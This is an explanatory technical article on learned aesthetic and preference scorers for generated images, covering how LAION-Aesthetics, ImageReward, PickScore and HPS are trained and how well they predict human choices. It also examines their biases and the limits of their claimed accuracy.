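# Learned aesthetic and preference scorers for generated images: what they measure and how they fail

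## What are preference and aesthetic scorers, and what are they used for?

Preference and aesthetic scorers are neural networks that give an image a single number estimating how much people like it. Developers train them on human judgements of existing images, then use them to score images that nobody has judged. They are mostly used with text-to-image generators, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture and can produce far more pictures than anyone could look at. The best-known scorers are the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, and three from 2023: ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), now in its third version.

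The LAION predictor is an aesthetic scorer, which takes only the image as input. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a model that predicts the rating people gave when asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS are preference scorers, which take both the prompt and the image and were trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. A preference scorer can therefore give a low score to an attractive image that doesn't match its prompt, a mismatch that an aesthetic scorer can't detect.

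### From prompt to image

Most generators in this field are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network uses the prompt to estimate which part of the current image is noise. The random seed sets the starting noise, so changing the seed changes the picture for the same prompt, often making it better or worse, as Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2*.

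Another setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the generator combines them. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

where ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the formula returns the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes: the image follows the text more closely and its colours grow more vivid, until it becomes oversaturated and visibly flawed. People tend to like vivid colour, so this one dial can shift both human votes and scores.

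Most early scorers build on CLIP, an OpenAI model with two encoders. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for a text. Training places the embeddings of an image and its caption close together in a shared space, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well the text fits the image. An image can fit its text without being appealing, so CLIP's similarity on its own is a poor guide to which image people prefer. The LAION predictor is a small model that reads CLIP's image embedding and outputs a rating. PickScore is a CLIP model trained further on human choices.

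Each pairwise preference records a prompt, two images made from it, and which one a person picked. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected more than half a million of these preferences through a web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the loser, and they compared again. As *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out, a scorer trained on pairs like these has a different task, which is to rate images one at a time. Getting scores from choices depends on a statistical assumption about how the two are related.

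### What was wrong with the older metric

Before scorers existed, researchers mostly compared generators by FID, the Fréchet inception distance. They pass a set of generated images and a set of real photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarise the features of each set by a mean m and a covariance matrix C. FID is the distance between the two summaries, with g for generated and r for real:

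$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C_r + \operatorname{tr} C_g - 2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{C_r C_g}$$

A lower FID is better. FID doesn't take prompts into account, so shuffling the images among the prompts doesn't change it. It also describes a whole set of images, so it can't be used to choose one image over another. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised this second objection in *ImageReward*.

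Kirstain and colleagues compared FID and PickScore directly, under conditions they chose to suit FID. They took 100 random captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, and generated images for each caption with nine settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Friends and colleagues of the team ranked the nine images for every caption, which gave each setting a win rate against the others. The team then calculated win rates from PickScore and from FID, and found that their correlations with the human win rates were 0.917 and −0.900, respectively.

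FID does not use the prompt, so one would expect roughly no correlation rather than a strong negative one. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale is the cause. High guidance produces vivid pictures, which people usually pick, but these look less like the snapshots in MS-COCO, which worsens FID. If they are right, the experiment mostly measures the effect of guidance, and its nine settings of three generators cannot show how FID ranks generators that each run at their own best setting.

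Xu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They searched for the best guidance value for each of six generators before computing FID, and had people rank the generators on 100 prompts from real users. The rank correlation between FID and the human order was 0.09. DALL-E 2 had by far the best FID but people ranked it third, while Openjourney, which people ranked first, came fifth on FID. ImageReward matched the human order exactly on the user prompts, but its correlation fell to 0.77 on the MS-COCO captions used to compute FID, so the captions account for some of FID's failure. The two tests suggest that FID is a poor guide to human preference. The near-perfect reversal in Kirstain and colleagues' test seems to result from how they varied the guidance.

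PickScore broadly matches people's preference for higher guidance scales between 3 and 9. *Guidance Matters* raised the scale to 20 with Stable Diffusion XL and found that HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP similarity scores kept rising even though the images had begun to degrade. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at 20. Scores from PickScore and the LAION predictor did not rise steadily.

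Papers still report FID despite these problems. *BAFIS* (2026), which compared newer generators on portraits of people in various occupations, again found that FID disagreed with human votes. But *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) reports FID over 10,000 MS-COCO captions, alongside PickScore and HPSv3. Reporting them together is reasonable because, as *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) explains, each is used to measure something different. FID is used for resemblance to real images, other metrics for prompt alignment, and learned scorers for preference.

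### Four uses

Aesthetic scorers were first used to filter training data. LAION ran its predictor over 2.37 billion web images with English captions. By Schuhmann's count, 1.2 billion scored 4.5 or higher, 600 million scored 5 or higher, 12 million reached 6, and 625,000 reached 6.5. A cut at 5 thus discards about three-quarters of the images. The developers of Stable Diffusion used this cut for part of the first version's training. According to the training record published by CompVis, the group behind the model, the earliest checkpoint learned from LAION's English-language images at large and later ones from an "improved aesthetics" subset. Developers still filter this way. *MONET* (2026), an open training set, drops images from its two largest web sources if their aesthetic score is below 5.0. Some developers now build their own filters. The one behind *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example,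 learned from pairwise judgements made by people or by other models.

A scorer can also rank generators. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gave 11 generators the same 12,000 prompts, 1,000 from each of 12 categories such as animals, food and architecture, and averaged the HPSv3 score of each generator's images. Kolors came top with 10.55, just ahead of Flux-dev with 10.43, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 came last with −0.24. They then compared several metrics with a human ranking of the generators:

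| Metric | Rank correlation with people |
| --- | --- |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 |
| PickScore | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 |
| LAION-type aesthetic score | 0.76 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.30 |

The same team built HPSv3 and the benchmark, so HPSv3's lead warrants some caution. The aesthetic score does not use the prompt, yet it ranks generators about as well as ImageReward, while CLIP, which measures little except fit to the prompt, does badly. At least on these prompts, human preferences among generators seem to depend mostly on how good the images look.

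In best-of-N selection, a generator makes N images for one prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried it with N = 100, using five random seeds for each of 20 versions of the prompt, some padded with words like "breathtaking" and "award-winning". Over 100 prompts, human raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to a random image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to the image with the highest aesthetic score 85.1% of the time. The aesthetic scorer's choice therefore did worse against PickScore's choice than the random image did. Raters never compared the aesthetic scorer's choice with the random image directly, but the result suggests that a scorer that ranks whole generators tolerably can still be bad at choosing a single image.

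Best-of-N wastes compute, since it discards 99 images to keep one. The alternative is to train the generator itself to produce high-scoring images, using the scorer as a reward model. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 with ImageReward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference scorer combined with several other checks. Most of them work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users vote blind between two generators' images. The model's leaderboard rating rose from 1132.8 to 1202, and on the usual Elo scale a lead of that size means winning about 60% of head-to-head votes. The choice of scorer also matters. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes training the generator Qwen-Image twice by the same method, once on HPSv3 and once on HPSv3++. Across 100 prompts, 12 annotators chose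 the image from the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time.

### A number in place of people

In all four uses, the scorer is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for one that is hard to find out. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes scorers as proxies for image quality and notes that developers who evaluate with them assume a higher score means a better generator. Whether that assumption holds depends on how far the conditions of use differ from the conditions the scorer was trained under.

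Scorers can be used on images and captions very different from those they were trained on. PickScore was trained on the choices of people its developers found through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, who were comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries. Researchers in late 2026 apply it to generators that did not exist then, on captions those people did not write. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced about 60% of the LAION predictor's training images to an online photography contest, where members voted on each picture as an entry on a set theme. The predictor scores any image, without reference to a theme. The computer-vision researchers who first assembled the contest data had warned that without such context it is hard to know what a model trained on the scores measures.

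Using a scorer to choose images or train a generator, rather than only to measure images, selects for the scorer's errors. If a developer keeps the top-scoring image of 100, or trains a generator to raise the score, images the scorer overrates are favored along with the good ones. When the score rises but the quality people see does not, researchers call this reward hacking.

Even a scorer that predicted people's votes perfectly would miss some of what they value, because a choice made at a glance reflects only part of it. Someone who asked for a poster with four named objects may vote for the more striking of two pictures and notice later that an object is missing. Ban and colleagues trained a preference scorer on about five million votes from Arena and concluded that such votes capture general appeal but are "largely blind" to things like whether every requested object is there, so they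 added a separate checklist based on each prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had earlier noticed a milder form of this problem in PickScore, which often ranks the prettier image above the one CLIP's similarity favours, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents a data set for refining generators, found HPSv2 and HPSv3 too lenient for its purposes, since both often missed small mismatches with the prompt and common visual flaws.

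A quick choice is still a real preference, and it may be most of what matters for an advertisement or a book cover. Kirstain and colleagues emphasize that the prompt's author also knows things no other judge does. The author starts with an idea, writes a prompt that leaves some of it out, and judges the images against the idea, whereas a hired annotator has only the prompt. "The image people prefer" can therefore mean the one the prompt's author wanted or the one a stranger finds attractive, and a scorer's single number does not show which.

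## How are human judgements turned into a score?

The developers of a scorer collect prompts, generate images from them, have people judge the images according to instructions, and convert the judgements into labels. They then take a network already trained on images and text (the backbone) and adjust its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how poorly its outputs fit the labels. How the developers collect and label the data strongly affects what the score means.

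The table compares the main designs, including one scorer not yet mentioned, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). Zhang, Wang and colleagues built MPS to score several qualities separately, as described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. BLIP, like CLIP, is a model of images and captions, and Qwen2-VL is a general-purpose model that reads pictures and text.

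| Scorer | Backbone | Human labels | What raters did | When appeal and prompt conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP-L, image encoder only | 428,632 rated images | Scored single images from 1 to 10 | No prompt |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | Rated each image, then ranked 4 to 9 | Fidelity and harmlessness usually come first |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 comparisons | Chose one of two, or a tie | The user decides |
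| HPS v2 | CLIP-H | 798,090 pairs | Ranked four or more images | Appeal and fidelity come first |
| MPS | CLIP-H with added layers | 918,315 pairs | Rated two images from 1 to 5 on four dimensions | Each has its own rating |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.5 million pairs | Mostly chose one of two | The rater decides, but not on prompt match alone |

### Ratings of single images

The LAION predictor is the simplest of the six. CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding *e*, which the software scales to length one. In the version of the code published with an image-quality library, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the embedding then passes through five layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Networks normally have a nonlinear function between layers, but here those lines are commented out. Five linear steps in a row amount to one, so the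 whole predictor reduces to

$$\text{score} = w \cdot e + b$$

where *w* is a fixed direction in CLIP's embedding space and *b* is a constant. An image scores highly if its embedding points along *w*. The predictor can't learn that a feature is good in one kind of picture and bad in another, unless CLIP's embedding already represents the combination.

Schuhmann also trained networks with nonlinear functions, and some of them fitted the ratings slightly better than the linear network. He chose the linear network because its ranking of LAION's images looked best in his "subjective view".

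The ratings came from three collections. Taylor and colleagues found that the 255,530 contest photographs had an average of 210 ratings each, the 146,372 generated images had 1.2, and the 26,730 images in a set collected for logos and lettering had about 1.5. Because the predictor learns each image's average rating, one person's rating of a generated image counts as much as the average of about 200 ratings of a photograph.

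Averaging also discards disagreement. A picture that half the voters love and half dislike can end up with the same target score as one that everybody finds passable. In the contest data, the photographs with the most divided votes tended to be unconventional. Scores were also lower in contests on themes such as fear, so a model trained on votes pooled across themes may learn to give grim subjects lower scores.

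Comparing two images generated from the same prompt avoids some of this, because both images have the same subject and raters don't need their own sense of what a 6 means.

### Prompts and images

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. They selected 10,000 diverse prompts, of which 8,878 remained after annotation.

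Wu and colleagues used the same collection for HPS v2 but objected to some of its prompts. About 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site. A generator whose training data lacked those words may not respond to them, so Wu and colleagues thought it unfair to test generators on such prompts. Some prompts also contradict themselves, for example by asking for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism.

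To fix this, they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as one-sentence descriptions of the image, without modifiers unrelated to the main content, such as resolution, lighting, authors and platforms. One prompt asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the style of two named artists. ChatGPT changed it to "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." Another asked for Robert Redford as a Star Wars character, and ChatGPT kept the character but left out Redford.

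The generators used the rewritten prompts, so HPS v2 had fewer chances to learn whether an image matches the style the prompt's author asked for. In cases like the Redford prompt, the rewriting also removed some of the content. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have introduced a bias, but they found no pattern of bias.

Kirstain and colleagues left their users' prompts as typed, but weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency to keep popular prompts from dominating. By Wu and colleagues' count, 34.9% of the Pick-a-Pic comparisons use prompts that occur more than 50 times, although these make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts.

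The choice of images sets the range of quality a scorer learns from. HPS v2 was trained on images from four generators, the newest of them Stable Diffusion 2.0, and ordinary photographs from MS-COCO. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs meant to mark the top of the scale. They selected these photographs partly with an aesthetic scorer. They had found that LAION's predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 images of their own and kept the top-scoring tenth of each category. HPSv3 presumably inherited some of that scorer's preferences.

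### What the instructions reward

In their guide for raters, Wu and colleagues said to rank the image with more appeal and fidelity higher, "even if Image (B) aligns better with the prompt". Raters were to let the prompt decide only when the images were about equally attractive. One example used the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". Raters were told to rank a well-drawn cat with elf-like ears where the horns should be above an image that was blurred, repetitive and badly deformed.

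HPS v2 may be reproducing its labels correctly when it gives a high score to an attractive image that leaves out something in the prompt, a behaviour it has been criticised for. More data collected under the same annotation guide wouldn't change this.

Xu and colleagues set a similar but less strict priority for ImageReward. Their guide put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment with the prompt in most cases, but an image that clearly matched the prompt better could still win if it fell only slightly short on the other two. Fidelity included plausibility, so an image of someone eating noodles by hand counted as an error. Annotators first rated every image from 1 to 7 on alignment, on fidelity and overall, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies or violent content. They then dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images to a slot. The software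 did not accept rankings that contradicted the annotator's own ratings.

Harmlessness is a separate criterion, since a harmful image can be attractive and match its prompt exactly. ImageReward is the only one of these scorers whose raters had harmlessness as a named criterion, so its score partly reflects how acceptable an image is.

The Pick-a-Pic app gave users no criteria for choosing between images. A user might prefer an image because it fitted their idea, had nicer colours or made them laugh, and the PickScore labels don't record which. The app showed two images at a time and allowed ties. Kirstain and colleagues had also piloted showing four images, and two without ties, but this format gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters.

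Ma and colleagues' instructions for HPSv3 fall between these. Raters chose "the one you prefer" after considering detail, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions, and were warned not to judge by the match between text and image alone. For two example pairs that Ma and colleagues describe, raters took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds to decide, which leaves little time to check a long prompt clause by clause.

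Zhang and colleagues avoided fixing a priority among qualities by asking for four ratings of each image: aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment and an overall assessment. Detail quality includes texture and distorted hands, and alignment covers the number, attributes and positions of objects. In their comparison, PickScore correlated at 0.57 with the overall assessment, 0.44 with aesthetics, 0.35 with alignment and 0.11 with detail. A scorer trained on one undivided preference can evidently be a poor measure of some qualities that people can rate separately.

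### From rankings to pairs

Most training methods need pairwise comparisons, so developers split rankings into pairs. A ranking of *k* images without ties contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. For the HPS v2 training set, one annotator ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images. Each group gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090. The other 153,000 of the 798,090 pairs reported for the dataset belong to the test set. The six pairs from one ranking are not independent, because an annotator's carelessness may affect all of them. They also can never contradict one another, as separate choices sometimes do.

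Zhang and colleagues converted their 1-to-5 ratings into pairwise labels that record only which image was rated higher. If the ratings were equal, each image received a half. A pair rated 5 and 1 therefore gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each newly annotated pair and trained only on pairs where their measure of agreement exceeded 95%. This removes many mistakes, but also pairs on which people really do differ. They collected 1.17 million new comparisons, but 720,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used for training came from earlier datasets (250,000 from HPS v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward). Nearly half the labels therefore reflect whatever instructions, if any, the earlier annotators were given.

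### The loss

The assumption that links choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a person preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Xu and colleagues train ImageReward by making the observed choices as probable as possible under this assumption. For a prompt *T* with preferred image $x_i$ and rejected image $x_j$, the loss is

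$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_i) - f(T, x_j)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where *f* is the network's score. The loss is near zero when the preferred image is far ahead and grows when it is behind. Its slope with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ. A pair where the scorer gives the actual winner a 5% chance therefore pushes the gap 19 times as hard as one where it gives the winner 95%.

PickScore and HPS v2 use a loss that looks different. Kirstain and colleagues first convert the two scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

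$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}, \qquad \hat{p}_2 = 1 - \hat{p}_1$$

They then measure how far these are from the human label *p* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat{p}_i)$$

The label is (1, 0) if the person chose the first image, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. When the person chose the first image, the second term vanishes and log *p*₁ is zero, which leaves

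$$L = -\log \hat{p}_1 = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}} = -\log \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

This is ImageReward's loss. Ma and colleagues give the same derivation in their supplement and conclude that PickScore and ImageReward have the same objective. The losses differ only in how they treat ties. With the label (0.5, 0.5), PickScore's KL loss becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(4\hat{p}_1\hat{p}_2)$, which is zero when the scores are equal and positive otherwise. Training on a tie therefore pushes PickScore's two scores together, whereas ImageReward's loss has no term for ties.

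HPSv3 modifies the Bradley–Terry model. For each image the network outputs a mean and a spread, and the predicted preference is the average of σ over the two images' possible scores. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. For example, if the means differ by 0.8 and each spread is 1, the prediction drops from 69% to about 65%. When the spreads are wide, a wrong label adds less to the loss and distorts the weights less.

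### What a gap of 0.8 means

Suppose that PickScore gives two images of the same prompt 21.8 and 21.0. The gap is 0.8, and the predicted share of people who prefer the first is

$$\sigma(0.8) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} = \frac{1}{1.449} \approx 0.69$$

or 69%. If the first image had scored 21.3, the gap would be 0.3 and the prediction 57%, not much better than a coin toss. A 90% prediction takes a gap of 2.2. The absolute level of about 21 plays no part in any of this.

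The 69% is a prediction about which image people will choose, not a measure of how much better the first image is. Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 57% of people choose A and 43% choose B. Training pushes the score gap towards 0.3, which minimizes the expected loss. The target is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or people are split into two groups with strong, opposite tastes.

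The forecast is also specific to people like the raters, judging pairs like those in the training data. Few of the newly annotated pairs used to train HPSv3 were contested, so there is less reason to read its probabilities as vote shares when two images are closely matched.

### How the backbone reads the prompt

PickScore and HPS v2 keep CLIP's design. For PickScore, the score is

$$s(x, y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) \cdot T$$

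where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the image, the two *E*s are the encoders and *T* is a learned scaling factor. The image encoder compresses the picture into one list of numbers without having seen the prompt. If that list doesn't record how many boats are on the river, the prompt can't bring the information back. The design is cheap, though. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight graphics processors and ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons, which is less than one full pass through the data.

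ImageReward combines text and image features through cross-attention, which lets each word draw on particular regions of the picture. A small network then turns the result into a score. When Xu and colleagues used CLIP instead of BLIP on the same data, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They also had to freeze 70% of the backbone's layers because the model otherwise memorised its fairly small training set.

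MPS adds cross-attention and a prompt filter to CLIP. Each dimension has a list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. The filter hides the parts of the prompt that are barely related to the list, so one model can give an image a separate score for each of four dimensions.

HPSv3 passes the image and the prompt together through Qwen2-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, and a small network computes a score from the output. In Ma and colleagues' tests on their own data, replacing Qwen2-VL with CLIP lowered accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while replacing the uncertainty-aware loss with the plain one lowered it by 0.6.

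### Why raw scores don't compare

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning and depends on the scorer's design and training. ImageReward's scores have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, while HPSv3's average scores for different generators range from just below 0 to above 10. The LAION predictor predicts a rating from 1 to 10, and the differences between its scores can't be read as preference probabilities through the logistic function.

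Scorers also differ in their units. During training, HPS v2 divides the inner product of its embeddings by a learned temperature τ, but the published score is the inner product times 100. A gap between published scores can therefore go directly into the logistic formula only if τ is 0.01. Likewise, if PickScores are reported without the factor *T*, the reader has to multiply the gap between them by *T* before using the formula.

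Even two versions of the same scorer can produce scores on different scales. The download page for HPS v2, PyPI's *HPS v2* (2023), lists average scores for 22 generators under versions 2.0 and 2.1. The averages range from 23.55 to 27.86 under version 2.0 and from 14.51 to 31.34 under version 2.1, nearly four times the spread. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drops from 26.95 to 25.35 for the same images. The ranking also changes, with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 first under version 2.0 and fifth under 2.1. The developers warn users not to compare scores across the two versions.

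Converting score gaps into probabilities puts them in the same units, but the probabilities still mean different things. A 69% from ImageReward is a prediction about trained annotators following a guide that usually puts fidelity first, while a 69% from PickScore is a prediction about app users choosing as they pleased.

The developers of HPS v2 also warn that scores are only comparable between images made from the same prompt. Both images in a training pair share a prompt, so the loss would be unchanged if every image of a castle gained three points and every image of a dog lost two. Such offsets don't affect best-of-N selection, because all the candidates come from one prompt. They also cancel when benchmarks compare average scores, provided every generator gets the same list of prompts. But keeping every image above a fixed PickScore in a collection made from different prompts relies on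 comparisons across prompts, which the training never constrained.

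## How well do the scorers predict what people choose?

The standard measure of a preference scorer is pairwise accuracy. Researchers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which image each person chooses, and count how often the scorer gives that image the higher score. Random scoring would be right 50% of the time. The best achievable accuracy is well below 100%, because people often disagree about the same pair and the scorer's ranking can match only one of the two choices. An accuracy of 65% can therefore be poor or close to the limit, depending on how often people agree.

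The original accuracy figures for HPS, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 come from papers published in 2023. The test images came from the generators of that time, so the figures don't show how well the scorers predict people's choices among images made in 2025 or 2026.

### How often people agree

Xu and colleagues measured how often people agreed with each other before they tested ImageReward. On 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts, two of their hired raters chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two members of the research team did so 71.2% of the time. The published spread for the researchers is ±11.1 points, so the difference may be due to chance in a small sample.

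One figure in the same table is hard to believe. A rater agreed with the majority of raters on only 53.9% of pairs, less often than with another individual rater. Suppose that a share *q* of raters, at least half, choose the more popular image of a pair. A rater picked at random then agrees with the majority with probability *q*, and with another random rater with probability

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

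which is never larger than *q*. The 53.9% is probably an error, or the result of an unusual way of handling ties or of leaving out the rater's own vote.

The same formula gives a rough ceiling for any scorer tested against individual choices. Solving it for *q* gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 65.3% of pairs and every pair is equally contested, a scorer that always chose the more popular image would be right 77.7% of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if people were unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no scorer could do better than 65.3%. Real collections of pairs with this agreement rate lie between these extremes, so a scorer's maximum accuracy is between 65% and 78%.

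Agreement depends heavily on how different the two images are. In HPD v2, the dataset behind HPS v2, Wu and colleagues found that agreement averaged 78.1%, ranging from 61.6% for generators of similar quality to 93.1% for very unequal ones. A test set can therefore have a high agreement rate simply because it contains many easy pairs.

How often raters agree also depends on who they are. Xu and colleagues tested applicants and turned away those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other raters. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for MPS and kept 198 of their 210 recruits. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, then tested applicants on 20 of those pairs and required at least 16 correct answers. People recruited without such a test would probably agree less often.

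Agreement figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. Ma and colleagues report "convergence" among raters of 59.9% for HPD v2 and 76.5% for their own data, but they don't define the measure. Their figure for HPD v2 is 18 points lower than the agreement between two people that Wu and colleagues report.

### Accuracy against that yardstick

The table gives the 2023 accuracies in percent. HPS is the first version of the Human Preference Score. The Pick-a-Pic column uses a different metric, which gives half points for some ties, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the other two columns.

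| Scorer | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 56.8 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| HPS | 61.2 | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | – |
| One person | 65.3 | 78.1 against another person, 85.0 against the average | 68.0 |

ImageReward predicts a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. It is correct 65.1% of the time on its own test set, almost exactly the rate at which two raters agree. Agreement between two raters is the right comparison because Xu and colleagues had a single rater judge each prompt, with inspectors checking the work. On the smaller set of 778 pairs, ImageReward matched the raters' majority choice 70.5% of the time, but with a spread of ±18.6 points.

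ImageReward's accuracy rose only slightly with more training data, from 63.1% with 1,000 prompts to 65.1% with 8,000. Xu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that a larger dataset would improve the scorer further. But a gain of two points from eight times the data could also mean that ImageReward is getting close to the ceiling on such pairs. The ceiling is too uncertain to tell which explanation is right.

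A scorer with accuracy in the mid-60s is still useful for choosing among several images. Xu and colleagues had raters mark the best and the worst of eight images for each of 371 prompts. The image ImageReward scored highest was the raters' favourite for 39.6% of prompts, and the one it scored lowest was their least favourite for 49.1%. A random guess would be right for 12.5%. HPS and PickScore found the favourite about as often (39.9% and 38.3%), but included it in their top four for only 83.3% and 84.1% of prompts, compared with 90.8% for ImageReward. All three were better at finding the worst image than the best, perhaps because a deformed body is easier to recognise than a slightly better composition.

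HPS v2 agrees with the label on 83.3% of the pairs in its own test set. Two people agree with each other 78.1% of the time, and one person agrees with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. Ten people judged the test images, but each pair has only one label, so the label appears to combine their rankings. If so, 85.0% is the right comparison, and HPS v2 does slightly worse than a person. Wu and colleagues report both comparisons and point out that a scorer trained on many people's preferences can learn the average preference, which predicts one person's choices better than another person's preferences do.

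The 83.3% is also an average, and HPS v2's accuracy on individual pairs of generators ranged from 51.5% to 98.8%. At the low end it does little better than chance, and developers often care about those comparisons because a new version of a generator is usually only a little better than the last one.

### PickScore's "superhuman" accuracy

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman" because it scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while human experts scored 68.0%. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team, and they were trying to predict the choices of app users who had written the prompts themselves.

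The metric allows for ties. A scorer's answer earns one point if it matches the user's, half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. Scorers never produce equal scores, so Kirstain and colleagues counted a tie whenever a scorer's two predicted probabilities differed by less than a threshold. They chose the best threshold for each scorer on a separate set of 500 pairs.

This explains why chance is 56.8% rather than 50%. Someone who always answers "tie" earns a full point on every real tie and half a point on everything else. If a share τ of the pairs are ties, the result is

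$$\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\tau}{2}$$

which is 56.8% when 68 of the 500 test pairs are ties. The human experts could also declare ties, but nobody adjusted how readily they did so to suit the metric. This may have cost them a little.

The test set is too small to support a lead of 2.5 points. With 500 pairs, the 95% sampling error on a score near 70% is about ±4 points. Kirstain and colleagues report a much smaller error, ±0.142 on a score of 70.5, but it comes from training PickScore three times with different random seeds. It therefore measures how much the score changes with retraining, not how much it would change with another 500 pairs. PickScore and the experts judged the same pairs, which reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them. Even so, a lead of 2.5 points is within sampling error if one was right and the other wrong on more than about 40 of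 the 500 pairs.

Even if the lead held up in a larger test, it would show only that the scorer beat experts who knew the prompt but not the idea behind it. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and define superhuman performance on the task as beating an annotator who lacks that knowledge, but their abstract uses "superhuman" without that qualification.

A scorer can also predict a user's choices better than another person can without being a better judge of images. Suppose that for some kind of pair, 70% of people prefer image A. A randomly chosen person who follows their own taste will agree with a randomly chosen user 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a scorer that always rates A higher will agree 70% of the time. The scorer agrees more often because it follows the majority preference instead of one person's taste, and any scorer that has learned the average preference well should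 have this advantage.

Wu, Sun and colleagues had found the same pattern two months earlier in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023). They trained the first HPS on choices from a Discord channel where a bot answered each prompt with up to four images and the user sent one back for refinement. On 5,000 such choices, HPS picked the user's image 43.5% of the time and human participants picked it 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. The users were again choosing images for their own prompts, and they were choosing one to develop further, which a stranger might not take into account.

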